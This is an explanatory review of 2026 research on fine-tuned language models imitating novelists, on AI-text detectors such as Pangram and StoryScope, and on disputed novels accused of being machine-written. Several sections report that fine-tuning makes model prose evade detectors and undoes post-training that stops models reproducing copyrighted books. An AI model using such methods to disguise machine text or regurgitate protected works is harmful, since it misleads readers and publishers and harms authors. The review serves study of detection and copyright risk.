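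The same 28 writers also served as judges, though never of their own work, alongside 516 college-educated general readers in the United States and Britain. Each comparison paired a human passage with a machine passage. For *writing quality*, judges saw only these two passages and picked the better-written one. For *stylistic fidelity*, they also saw the real author's passage and picked the one closer to it in voice and style. Nobody told them which passages came from a machine. They made 10,920 choices, 6,600 about passages from prompted models and 4,320 about passages from fine-tuned models.

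### Training from descriptions

To fine-tune a model on one author, Chakrabarty and colleagues followed four steps:

1. They bought the author's books as e-books and cut the text into excerpts of 250 to 650 words that made sense on their own.
2. GPT-4o described what happens in each excerpt, in order, naming the characters and noting whether the narration was in the first or third person.
3. They trained another copy of GPT-4o to write the excerpt from the description. The input gave the description, the length and the author's name, and the target output was the author's own text.
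4. To get a new passage, they gave the fine-tuned model the description of a passage they had kept out of its training.

This method, called *instruction back-translation*, starts from a finished text and works backwards to an instruction that could have produced it. STRAP used the same reversal to recover Shakespeare's lines from plain paraphrases, but a description leaves out much more than a paraphrase does. One excerpt by Annie Ernaux opens "My father tried to kill my mother one Sunday in June", while GPT-4o's description of it begins with a daughter "recounting a traumatic event involving her parents". To produce the excerpt from this description, a model must learn Ernaux's bluntness, rhythm, imagery and choice of details.

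Some of the details that these models pick up from a novelist's work are content rather than style. In one test, the models had to imitate a Junot Díaz story about a man whose fiancée finds out that he has cheated on her with fifty women. The fine-tuned model used the word "fukú", the curse in Díaz's novel *The Brief Wondrous Life of Oscar Wao*, although the original passage doesn't mention it. One of the trained readers cited the word as a reason for finding the model's version closer to Díaz in style, so readers can evidently mistake borrowed content for similar style.

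The researchers also regenerated any of the model's passages that repeated wording from the original or left out part of the description. They then had GPT-4o correct the grammar, typing errors and any "awkward construction/ logical inconsistency". The human writers seem to have had no such editing, since one of their published passages still contains the misspelling "fanatasizing". The lack of editing probably lost them some votes on quality, though there is no way to tell how many.

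### What the readers chose

The researchers report the results as odds ratios. The *odds* of an event are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it didn't. Trained readers made 270 choices about the fidelity of fine-tuned passages and picked the machine in about 74% of them, or 200. The machine's odds were 200/70 = 2.86, and the human writers' odds were 70/200 = 0.35. The odds ratio is 2.86/0.35 = 8.16.

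Since every vote for the machine is also a vote against the human, this ratio is the square of the machine's odds. To turn it back into the share of choices, p, take the square root:

p = √OR / (1 + √OR)

A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 favours the human writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues call their ratio of 8.16 an "8-fold preference", but readers chose the machine about 2.86 times as often as the human (the square root of 8.16), or about 74% of the time (2.86/3.86).

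| Machine text | Question | Trained readers, odds ratio | Trained readers chose machine | General readers, odds ratio | General readers chose machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Fidelity | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Prompted | Quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Fine-tuned | Fidelity | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |
| Fine-tuned | Quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |

The percentages for prompted text are averages over the three chatbots. Because the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-4o, the most direct comparison is between its two versions. On fidelity, trained readers chose prompted GPT-4o 32% of the time and the fine-tuned version 74% of the time. On quality, the figures were 19% and 58%. The fine-tuned version's lead over human writers is much clearer on fidelity than on quality, where the 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 64%.

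Passages based on a Tony Tulathimutte story show how fine-tuning changed the writing. In the story, a man called Kant comes out as gay by email and gets only mild approval in reply. Prompted GPT-4o compares his draft subject lines to "tarot cards predicting his fate" and the weeks that follow to an overcooked noodle. The fine-tuned model compares the replies to "a turbocharged Like button". All three trained readers who compared the prompted version with a human writer's preferred the human one for its restraint. All three who compared the fine-tuned version with that same human text preferred the fine-tuned one, and one called the human text "very distant and expository".

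On fidelity, readers chose the machine's passage more than half the time for 29 of the 30 authors, from 51% for Ernaux to 99% for Roxane Gay. The exception was Tulathimutte, at 18%, although the two kinds of readers combined slightly preferred the machine's version of his story on quality. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that some unusual voices are hard to imitate. They may be right, but each author's figure depends on a single machine-written passage, and another attempt at Tulathimutte might have done better. The overall result has the same problem, because all 4,320 choices concern just 30 machine passages. The confidence intervals account for each reader making several choices, but not for the small number of passages, so they are probably too narrow.

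### Clichés and detection

Fine-tuning also made the text much harder to detect. The AI-text detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% (one of 30) of the fine-tuned ones. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. At the threshold the researchers used, neither detector flagged any of the human passages.

To find out what trained readers disliked about the prompted text, Chakrabarty and colleagues counted clichés. Claude Opus 4.1 listed the possible clichés in each passage, two of the researchers separately marked the ones they accepted, and only those that both had marked counted. They then computed

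cliché density = 100 × (words in clichés / words in the passage)

A 400-word passage with 12 words of cliché has a cliché density of 3. Across all 330 passages, cliché density had a correlation of 0.60 with Pangram's score, where 1 is a perfect match. The higher a prompted passage scored on Pangram, the less trained readers liked it, and cliché density accounted for 16.4% of that link. Adding two other features of style raised the figure to 25.4%. Clichés therefore explain part of the readers' dislike, but about three quarters of the link came from something the researchers did not measure.

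For the fine-tuned passages, cliché density accounted for 1.3% of the link, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning reduces the signs of machine writing instead of just hiding them. That is plausible, but this analysis is weak evidence for it because only one fine-tuned passage was above the threshold, which left little variation to explain. The confidence interval for how often trained readers would prefer an easily detected fine-tuned passage on quality runs from 37% to 89%.

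### Was it a fair contest?

The human writers were imitating other people, which is not what they usually do or what their programmes mainly teach. They had 20 samples to work from, plus whatever they had already read, while the fine-tuned model had trained on everything the researchers could buy. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a companion paper on the same experiment, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report that the fine-tuning data was on average 583 times the size of the prompt. They also concede that people with this training may not be good mimics. The experiment shows that a fine-tuned model can beat capable writers at imitation, but not that readers would prefer the model to the same writers working in their own voices.

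In the published experiment, readers saw the real author's passage only as a reference for judging fidelity, and never chose between it and an imitation. The researchers avoided that choice because readers might have recognised the original or looked it up. Lit Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*, an introduction to a podcast about the research, however, says that students preferred imitations of Díaz and others "to the writers themselves".

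The passages were also short, and the contestants were given the plot. The experiment didn't test whether they could invent events, keep track of them for 300 pages and decide what to leave out, as a novelist has to. Chakrabarty and Dhillon say that nobody can draw conclusions about long texts from it.

General readers had a clear preference on average but seldom agreed about particular passages. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, on which 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Kappa was between 0.41 and 0.67 for trained readers, and between 0.08 and 0.26 for general readers. With two equally popular options, a kappa of 0.08 means that two readers make the same choice about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The average is still meaningful, because a 70 to 30 split across 1,890 choices is not due to chance. But it may reflect a broad liking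 for certain qualities more than a judgement of each pair. General readers often explained their choices by saying that a passage flowed well or was easier to follow. One complained about the very long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, although he was famous for writing them.

The poor results for prompting may be out of date, since all three chatbots were 2024 models. A newer model might do better with 20 samples of a famous author's writing, although prompted GPT-5.4 failed with the obscure authors in the HyperStyler study.

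All the judging was blind, which matters most for the commercial conclusions. A book buyer who knows that a machine wrote a novel might reject it however good the prose is. Chakrabarty and colleagues call this an open question and add that a low enough price could win over buyers who would otherwise prefer a human author.

### The New York Times quiz

In March 2026 Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson of *The New York Times* published a quiz that asked readers to choose between human and machine prose. More than 86,000 people took part, and they preferred the machine prose 54% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite this as independent support for their findings.

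It supports only one of them. The online essay *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* explains that each of the quiz's five pairs matched a human text with a version Claude Opus 4.5 wrote "using its own voice". The quiz therefore involved no fine-tuning and no attempt to imitate the author. The closest comparison in the experiment is with prompted text, which general readers preferred on quality in 57% of choices. That figure is close to the quiz's, although the quiz used a much newer model. The vote split evenly on the literary fiction pair, whose human text came from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*.

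The critic Max Read was unimpressed, writing in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* that it is well established that non-experts modestly prefer machine text in blind comparisons. Leddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, points out that Claude had also picked the human passages, that some were not especially good, and that most readers of modern American poetry would recognise one of them at once. Anyone who recognised it was no longer judging blind. FlowingData (2026), a site about statistics and graphics, notes that short, isolated passages don't need the coherence of a longer text, and expects longer ones to favour human writers for now. The contest between trained writers and fine-tuned models has the same limitation.

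### How the writers took it

A few weeks after the judging, 21 of the 28 writers agreed to be interviewed. Chakrabarty and Dhillon had sent each of them 15 comparisons to read beforehand. In ten, a judge had preferred a machine's passage to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred a machine's passage to a colleague's. Because the writers were sent only comparisons that machines had won, including some won by prompted chatbots, the interviews show more about how they felt about losing than about how they saw the contest as a whole.

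Many of the writers were shaken. One felt "pretty horrified" at having failed to recognise the machine's writing, and another was "a little humbled, but mostly upset". A writer who had felt confident imitating Roxane Gay, the author the machine imitated best, came away with "doubts about my own grasp over language". Another went back to their own work to look for something a machine could not mimic.

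Several of the writers questioned their own judgement. One suspected that they had chosen the more readable passage over the more original one. Others attributed the result to having written for pay in limited time, whereas the model had a mass of the author's writing to find patterns in. One compared the sameness of AI prose with the "homogenizing impulse" of the master's programmes. If those programmes do make writers sound alike, their graduates may be easier to beat than most writers when distinctive voices are being compared.

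The writers disagreed about how machine competition would affect their careers. Some expected it to hurt new authors most, because readers might stop taking a chance on unfamiliar names. One thought novelists would keep their jobs because "people like to have a name attached to things". This prediction assumes that readers know the source of a text, and the experiment did not test such readers.

### Cost and the amount of text

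Fine-tuning GPT-4o cost $25 per million word pieces, which came to between $22 and $273 per author. Generating 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, cost another $3. The median total was $81 per author. Chakrabarty and colleagues compare this with the $25,000 that their writers would earn for a manuscript of that length, a saving of 99.7%. They offer the comparison as evidence for copyright cases that depend on harm to an author's market.

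A publisher that pays $25,000 gets a novel, whereas the $81 covers only disconnected passages. Reaching 100,000 words would take about 222 passages of 450 words each, and every one needs a description of what should happen in it. Somebody would then have to check the passages, join them and remove the contradictions. The researchers state that their estimate excludes this work. Producing a novel this way could still cost far less than $25,000, especially if another model wrote the descriptions, but the researchers did not try it.

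Authors who had published more were not easier to imitate. The training data ranged from 0.89 million word pieces for Tulathimutte, who had published two books, to 10.9 million for Orhan Pamuk. The amount of data explained 1.5% of the variation between authors in fidelity and 0.3% in quality, neither distinguishable from zero. The researchers infer that even authors with few books are easy to imitate. That holds only within the range they tested, and two books is still far more text than the few reviews or emails from which chatbots failed to imitate writers in earlier tests. Two books may also have been enough because all these authors are well known, and GPT-4o had probably been trained on much of their work before the researchers fine-tuned it.

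### Passages recalled from books

Evidence for this comes from *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which shares two authors with the original experiment. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues used nearly the same training recipe but looked for copying instead of style. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data, and compared the output with the real text.

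The researchers generated 100 passages for each summary and marked every run of five or more words that matched the book, excluding phrases already in the summary. Their main measure is the share of the book's words that fall inside at least one such run. For example, if one passage reproduces words 1 to 8 of the book and another reproduces words 6 to 20, all of the first 20 words count.

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 7.4% of a book on average, and its longest match was 26 words. After the researchers fine-tuned the models only on Haruki Murakami's novels, the models reproduced an average of 48.5% of books by 32 other authors, and the longest matches exceeded 460 words. Fine-tuned GPT-4o reproduced 92% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, mostly in runs of over 50 words.

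*Coraline* is an extreme case. In the tests on other authors, 77% of the covered words were in runs of only five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. At the average coverage, those longer runs make up roughly 3% of a typical book. The totals pool 100 attempts at each passage, so someone who generates a passage once would see much less copying. Even so, the untuned model never produced a match of 50 words, and a match of a few hundred consecutive words cannot be a coincidence.

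Murakami's novels do not contain the text of *Coraline*, so the models must have learned it earlier. Liu and colleagues argue that the books are already stored in the weights from the original training, that post-training trains a model not to reproduce them, and that fine-tuning undoes that training. They could test this on Llama 3.1 405B because Meta has released both the base and post-trained versions. The base model's coverage reached 92%. Post-training cut coverage to between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

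How much text a model reproduces also depends on the fine-tuning material. Models fine-tuned on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, reproduced about as much of Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* as models fine-tuned on Murakami. Models fine-tuned on machine-written stories reproduced very little. The researchers' explanation is that Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the models' original training data and the machine-written stories were not, so only the novels reactivated what the models had learned from that data. Models also recalled more from popular books than from obscure ones, so the risk is greatest for the authors people are most likely to imitate.

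Copying does not seem to explain why readers liked the fine-tuned imitations in the original contest. Chakrabarty and colleagues replaced any passage that repeated wording from the original, then compared each final passage with all the books by the author it imitated. The Kazuo Ishiguro imitation had the largest overlap, with 20 words in four short phrases making up 10.2% of the text. The Ben Lerner imitation had no matching phrases. Readers preferred both to the human versions on fidelity 94% of the time.

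Someone without the books could easily miss a copied passage, because it may not come from the scene they asked for. Liu and colleagues traced 40% of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words to a different part of the book from the one summarized. One excerpt from Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in responses to 23 different summaries.

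## StoryScope and the detection of machine-written fiction

Searching a manuscript for copied sentences finds only the text that a model reproduced word for word from its training data. To judge the rest, editors and researchers often use AI-text detectors such as Pangram. These detectors respond mainly to style, and fine-tuning can change a model's style enough to evade them. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to recognise machine-written stories by their plots, characters and handling of time.

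### How a trained detector works

Some detectors, such as the free program Binoculars, use language models to measure how predictable a text is, since machine text tends to be more predictable than human text. These detectors can mistake famous documents such as the Declaration of Independence for machine text, because language models were trained on those documents and predict them well. Pangram is instead a neural network trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing.

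In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) describe how their company trained an early version of the classifier. They began with about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier. For each one they used in training, a language model wrote a "synthetic mirror", a text on the same subject and of about the same length. For a restaurant review, the prompt gave the restaurant, the star rating and the word count. Without mirrors, the classifier could have learned to recognize the subjects common in machine-written text instead of its style.

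Most examples soon became too easy for the network to learn from. The company then ran it on millions more human texts, collected the ones it wrongly flagged, made mirrors of those, and trained it again on both. Repeating this cut the false positive rate, the share of human texts that the detector labels machine-written, from 2.29% to 0.02% on texts kept out of training. The finished network labels texts without giving reasons.

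### What "78% AI-generated" measures

Since version 3, Pangram has estimated how heavily a machine edited a text. To train such a model in *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) had chatbots edit human texts and measured how much each edited version differed from the original. They then trained a network to estimate that difference from the edited version alone. They did not try to label individual words as human or machine-written, because when a chatbot rewrites someone's paragraph, every sentence combines the person's ideas with the machine's wording.

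In *Pangram 3.3* (2026), Masrour, Spero and colleagues explain the resulting scale, which runs from 0 to 1. A score up to 0.25 means human, the next two quarters mean light and moderate assistance, and 0.75 or more means AI. For a long text, the program scores many short stretches, or windows. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) turns these into one figure for a whole book:

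score = 100 × (windows not labelled "Human Written") / (all windows)

If the detector flags 156 of a novel's 200 windows, the novel scores 78%, whether a chatbot wrote those windows or only polished them. The score is neither the probability that the author cheated nor the share of words that a machine chose. Other ways of combining the windows would give other percentages, so a published score means little without the formula and the version of the detector.

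The score also does not identify who used a chatbot. The author may have asked for a draft, or a freelance editor may have run a human draft through a chatbot without telling anyone. Revision by hand makes the score even harder to interpret. When expert editors reworked machine-written texts, Thai and colleagues' scores fell by an average of 0.33.

Individual flagged sentences are weaker evidence than the overall result for a text. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that identical sentences changed category when the text around them changed. It also describes an article that openly reproduced passages by ChatGPT. Pangram rated the article 93% human and labelled segments containing some of the ChatGPT passages as human with high confidence.

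### Error rates

The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on passages of about 500 words. Of the 165 passages of human fiction, all published before 2022, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 16, or 10%. Anand and colleagues also found that Originality.ai leans towards classifying text as machine-written.

Making no errors in 165 passages is a good result, but a detector with an actual false positive rate of 1.8% would do the same about one time in twenty. Larger samples are more informative. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) ran Pangram on web pages from before 2022, and *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) ran it on scientific abstracts.

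| Test of Pangram | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, fiction | 0 of 165 | 0 of 99 from a plain prompt, 1 of 99 imitating an author |
| Visokay and colleagues, web pages | 2 of 20,100 | 29% of a separate set of non-English texts |
| *Large Language Model Turnover*, abstracts | 1 of 5,000 | 27% to 45% of AI-rewritten abstracts, depending on the field |

The false positive rates are close to the company's own figure of 0.0041%, or about one human text in 24,000, given in *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026). The report also states that Pangram misses only 0.34% of machine texts, far less than it missed among the abstracts and the non-English texts. Pangram rarely labels human writing as machine-written, but it misses a good deal of machine text outside ordinary English prose. Genre made a large difference in Epoch AI's test,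 where Pangram missed 25 of 99 imitations in scientific writing and only one in fiction.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested human-written abstracts that a chatbot had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64% of those from 2013 to 2015, but none of the unedited originals. Those flags are correct if a journal bans chatbots altogether, but false accusations if it allows them for proofreading. Programs that disguise machine text are a bigger problem, because Pangram and GPTZero each missed more than 96% of the rewrites disguised this way.

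Evidence on translated and second-language writing comes mostly from Pangram itself. Masrour and colleagues report false positives for 0.17% of academic texts put through Google Translate (one text in 600) and for 0.49% of poems. Pangram acknowledges that version 3.3 does slightly worse than its predecessor on translated text. Emi and Spero found no false positives among 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English, and a rate of 0.09% among 5,600 essays by undergraduates in Asia. If a chatbot translates a novel, a detector may correctly flag the English sentences as machine-written even though a person wrote the book.

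Users also need to know which version of Pangram produced a result, since the company has also released a smaller, open model. Visokay and colleagues adjusted this model to flag 1% of human texts in a standard collection. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones.

### What a flag means when most authors are human

A low false positive rate matters because human manuscripts usually outnumber machine-written ones. Suppose a publisher receives 1,000 manuscripts, 50 of them machine-written, and its detector catches 97% of those 50, or 48.5 on average.

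| False positive rate | Machine-written manuscripts flagged | Human manuscripts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48.5 | 9.5 | 16%, about one in six |
| 0.01% | 48.5 | 0.095 | 0.2%, about one in 500 |

The general formula is

share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + cb)

where f is the false positive rate, b is the share of manuscripts that are machine-written, and c is the share of those that the detector catches. If only 5 of the 1,000 manuscripts were machine-written, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would be wrong in about two flags out of three. The same happens, only worse, if the machine-written manuscripts are hard to catch. With 50 of them and a catch rate of 3%, which is what Pangram managed on the passages by fine-tuned models, 86% of the flags would be wrong.

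A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes. Visokay and colleagues ran the open Pangram model and Binoculars on 1.77 million English pages from before 2022. The two detectors flagged 5,278 pages in common, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. Two detectors with independent errors and a 1% false positive rate each would both flag about 0.01% of human texts. Two versions of Pangram are less useful as a check on each other because they tend to miss the same machine texts.

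### Word habits as evidence

Readers who suspect AI use in a text often point to particular words. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that "notably" appeared 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, "consequently" 21 times as often and "additionally" 6 times as often.

Even a ratio of 27 has limited use for detection. Suppose people write "notably" once in 100,000 words and chatbots write it 27 times. The word would appear in about 13% of machine-edited passages of 500 words and 0.5% of human ones. Finding it in a passage that short would be evidence of machine editing, but most machine-edited passages would not contain it. Finding it in a novel of 100,000 words would be much weaker evidence, because a human author would use it once on average.

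Such habits also change from model to model, and anyone can delete them. Russell and colleagues note that GPT-5.4 uses far fewer em dashes than earlier models. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) found that people who know chatbot prose well can still judge it accurately. A list of suspicious words is much less reliable than that experience.

### How StoryScope works

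Russell and colleagues took 10,272 human short stories from Books3, a large collection of copyrighted books. A language model derived a prompt of up to 120 words from each story, giving names, a setting and a conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 each wrote a story from every prompt, apart from 24 refusals. Together with the human originals, this made 61,608 stories, averaging 4,753 words.

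The researchers then built the detector in four steps:

1. For 600 stories from 100 prompts, GPT-5.1 filled in a structured template covering the characters and their motives, the events and their causes, the setting, the order of time and so on. The template left out most of the original wording.
2. GPT-5.1 compared the six templates for each prompt and proposed questions that might separate the authors, such as "Does the narration directly address the reader?" After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 304 questions, which they call features.
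3. Gemini 3 Flash read the full text of every story and answered all the questions. On a sample of 240 answers, it agreed with two human readers about as well as they agreed with each other.
4. A classifier made of many small decision trees learned to tell human stories from machine ones using only the answers.

They measured success by F1, which combines *precision* (the share of stories given a label that deserve it) and *recall* (the share of stories deserving a label that get it):

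F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Each score below is the average of the F1 for human stories and the F1 for machine stories, measured on 8,262 stories that the classifier was not trained on.

| Input to the classifier | Score |
|---|---|
| 257 narrative features | 93.2 |
| 39 style features | 85.8 |
| All 304 features | 96.0 |
| The 30 most reliable narrative features | 84.8 |
| Raw text, read by a trained neural network | 99.9 |

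A model using only narrative features achieves 97% of the score of a model that also uses style features (93.2 / 96.0). Style features alone achieve 89%. The two sets largely carry the same information, so the 3% gap does not measure style's full contribution. The narrative score stayed at 93.2 when the researchers matched human and machine stories for length, so length does not explain the result.

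The neural network that read the raw text did better than any set of features, so StoryScope's advantage is that people can see what its classifications are based on. It makes far too many errors to support an accusation. The published scores imply that the narrative classifier labelled about 11% of the human stories machine-written. In the hypothetical pile of 1,000 manuscripts, about two thirds of those it flagged would be human-written.

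### What separates the stories

| Feature | Human stories | Machine stories |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions appear mainly as bodily sensations | 38% | 81% |
| The narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| The protagonist's choice resolves the plot | 46% | 69% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The story names specific works or authors | 47% | 24% |
| The protagonist's choices are morally ambiguous | 59% | 38% |

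Machine-written stories explain their meaning more and have tidier plots, while human-written ones use more flashbacks and jumps in time. No single feature is enough to identify a machine-written story, so the classifier adds up many weak clues. For example, over half of the narrators in human-written stories comment on the theme, and narrators in machine-written stories are only 1.5 times as likely to do so.

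The models' stories also resemble one another. For 57.8% of the prompts, the human story had the most unusual combination of features among the six stories, compared with the 16.7% expected by chance. Still, the classifier scored 68.4 at identifying which of the six authors wrote a story, partly because GPT-5.4 often uses gossip to advance its plots and the tension in Claude's stories rises unusually little.

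The human stories came from published anthologies, and some are classics by writers such as Poe. Beginners' stories may well have simple plots and stated morals, and Russell and colleagues did not test whether the classifier would label such stories machine-written.

StoryScope's line between narrative and style is also debatable. The largest gap in the table is in whether a character "felt afraid" or had a tightening chest, which is at least as much a choice of wording as of plot. StoryScope classed a feature as style only if judging it required the prose itself. A stricter definition of narrative would have moved some of the strongest clues to style and probably lowered the 97%.

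### Fine-tuned models and plots supplied by a person

Russell and colleagues tested whether changing a story's style would defeat the narrative classifier. Gemini rewrote 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, purple prose and other traits of machine writing, and the classifier's score fell only from 95.5 to 93.9. But these were local edits by the same model that wrote the stories. No published study seems to have tried StoryScope on stories by a model fine-tuned on a novelist's works.

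It is unclear whether StoryScope would detect longer stories from the models that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained. The models learned from excerpts of at most 650 words, which contain little information about subplots or the shape of a whole story, so their longer stories might still have plots typical of machine-written fiction. But each model does learn from the excerpts how its author shows emotion and whether the narrator explains the theme. These features are among StoryScope's best clues, so imitating them could make the stories harder to detect.

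Every machine story in the experiment started from a human author's premise. The findings therefore cover stories that a chatbot writes from a one-paragraph prompt, but not stories it writes from a person's scene-by-scene outline, where the subplots, the order of events and the ending would all come from the person.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. One of them works for the company that makes Pangram. They asked separately who had written a text's prose and who had supplied its ideas, including the events of a story. When the ideas were human and the prose was a machine's, IdeaLens, a detector of machine ideas, credited the ideas to a person 93% of the time. The chatbot Claude Fable 5.2, given only the text and a prompt, did so 99% of the time. A detector that looks only at plot would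 presumably attribute such texts to a person too. But this group included human documents that a chatbot had merely polished, some with about 2% of the words changed, so the result is weak evidence about novels generated from an outline.

Desai and colleagues also tested the detectors on stories that people had written in their own words from a chatbot's ideas. IdeaLens identified the ideas as machine-generated in 68% of these stories, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 98%. Pangram classified 96% of the stories as human-written, which is correct for the prose. Pangram would therefore not help a publisher detect machine-made plots in such stories.

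## Novels and prize stories accused of being machine-written in 2026

In 2026, publishers, agents and prize juries had to decide what to do about books and stories that detectors had flagged or readers suspected. Most of the writers deny using AI to write them. The table shows where five of these disputes stood in early December 2026.

| Work and author | Main evidence | Author's answer | Outcome |
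|---|---|---|---|
| *Shy Girl*, Mia Ballard | Readers' complaints about the prose; a detector score of 78% | Someone who edited the book used AI | Hachette cancelled the US edition and withdrew the British one |
| *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, Jerry Falade | Answers about AI that his agents found inconsistent | He used AI only for research | His agents withdrew the book, and he lost a deal worth about $2.4 million |
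| *C'était ça ou mourir*, Thélyson Orélien | Detector results; AI-related traces in file metadata | He denies using AI | The Goncourt academy removed the book from its list, and two publishers dropped him or the book |
| *Wild Horse Country*, Kathryn O'Connor Mertens | A flag from one detector | She wrote it herself and has drafts and notes | Her agent withdrew the book and is unwinding foreign deals |
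| "The Blue Fighter", Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza | A detector flag and a critic's close reading | He denies using AI | The Caine Prize said it would look into the claim without detectors |

### *Shy Girl*

Ballard's horror novel, self-published in February 2025, is about a young woman in debt who agrees to live as a rich man's pet. Wall, in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*, traces the suspicions to a Reddit post from mid-2025. The poster, who claimed to be a book editor, complained that almost every noun had an adjective in front of it, that the book was full of similes, and that descriptions came in lists of three. Readers on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube took up the discussion.

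Hachette nevertheless published the novel in Britain that November and planned an American edition under its Orbit imprint for the following spring. Thad McIlroy, a consultant quoted in Publishers Weekly (2026), finds it hard to believe that nobody at Hachette knew about the suspicions. He says online discussion is the main reason publishers buy self-published books.

Pangram's founder, Max Spero, then ran a test that suggested 78% of the text was AI-generated. The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books* reports that *The New York Times* also ran several detection tools and found gaps in logic, melodramatic adjectives and too many groups of three. The newspaper took its evidence to Hachette, which announced on 19 March 2026 that it was cancelling the American edition and withdrawing the British one. *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated* (Somers, 2026) reports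 Hachette's statement that Orbit had made the decision before the article appeared. Both accounts can be true, since the reporters contacted Hachette before they published. The Daily Beast notes that Hachette told reporters it had carried out a "lengthy investigation", but Wall found no definitive statement from the company about how the book was written.

Ballard says that someone who edited the self-published version used AI without her knowledge. Publishers Weekly calls this person a friend, while Wall calls them an acquaintance Ballard had hired. Ballard told *The New York Times* that she was pursuing legal action and that her name was "ruined for something I didn't even personally do".

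The score of 78% and the surplus adjectives fit both Ballard's account and the accusation, because Pangram also flags human writing that a chatbot has reworked, and chatbots add adjectives when editing. The best evidence would be a dated copy of the file she sent to the editor, since comparing it with the published text would show what changed.

### *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*

Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student at Southern Methodist University in Dallas, lost the deal for his crime novel, although his agents never said that a machine had written it. Fourteen publishers had bid for the book, and Minotaur, an imprint of Macmillan, had won. Arts Lounge NYC (2026) reports a price of $2.4 million for two books, while The InSneider's *AI Scandal Rocks Publishing World*, which broke the story, reports $2.5 million to $4 million.

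The agents initially accepted Falade's assurance that he had not used AI for writing or editing. KERA's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026), citing the trade magazine The Bookseller, reports that another editor raised concerns halfway through the submission process, and that Falade then gave conflicting answers about his use of AI. On 29 July 2026 the agents withdrew the novel. They told publishers in an email, which The InSneider reprinted, that they were "no longer able to authenticate" how the manuscript had developed.

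Falade says nobody asked him about AI, which contradicts the agents' account. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) reports that he admits using AI for research, has hired a lawyer and still hopes to publish the book. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) reports that he ran an open model on his own computer and asked it about, among other things, the chemistry of disposing of a body. He says he has time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages that document the book's development.

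The agents have not said publicly which of his answers changed. A writer might honestly say that he wrote a book without AI and mention only later that a chatbot had answered his research questions, which an agent could take as a change in his account. The contradiction may also have been far more serious, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the answers.

Detectors seem to have played no part in the agents' decision. Falade feared that someone had put his book through faulty software, but his agent, Marc Gerald, replied that the agency had not used any. SmarterArticles reports that some trade publications ran the manuscript through Pangram, and that a journalist's software report counted 46 em dashes and 18 sentences of the form "not X, but Y". If those counts cover an 80,000-word novel, they amount to about one em dash every 1,700 words and one such sentence every 4,400, which is unremarkable,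 though the same counts would be striking in a single chapter.

The first doubts came from a human reader, and readers can be wrong. SmarterArticles describes a 2026 experiment in which 119 people saw pairs of excerpts of about 100 words, one from a detective novel by Agatha Christie or Dorothy L. Sayers and the other a rewrite by GPT-4.1. They identified GPT-4.1's version in 297 of 595 attempts, no better than chance. However, an editor with a whole manuscript has much more text to judge, and people who often use chatbots for writing do far better.

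Plagiarism Today finds it telling that the agents themselves gave up the deal, since a 15% commission would have been worth at least $300,000. Their decision does suggest serious doubts, but agents also depend on publishers' trust, and selling a book that later became a scandal could have cost them more than the commission. Falade says everyone was protecting their reputation, but neither his explanation nor Plagiarism Today's argument is evidence of how he wrote the novel.

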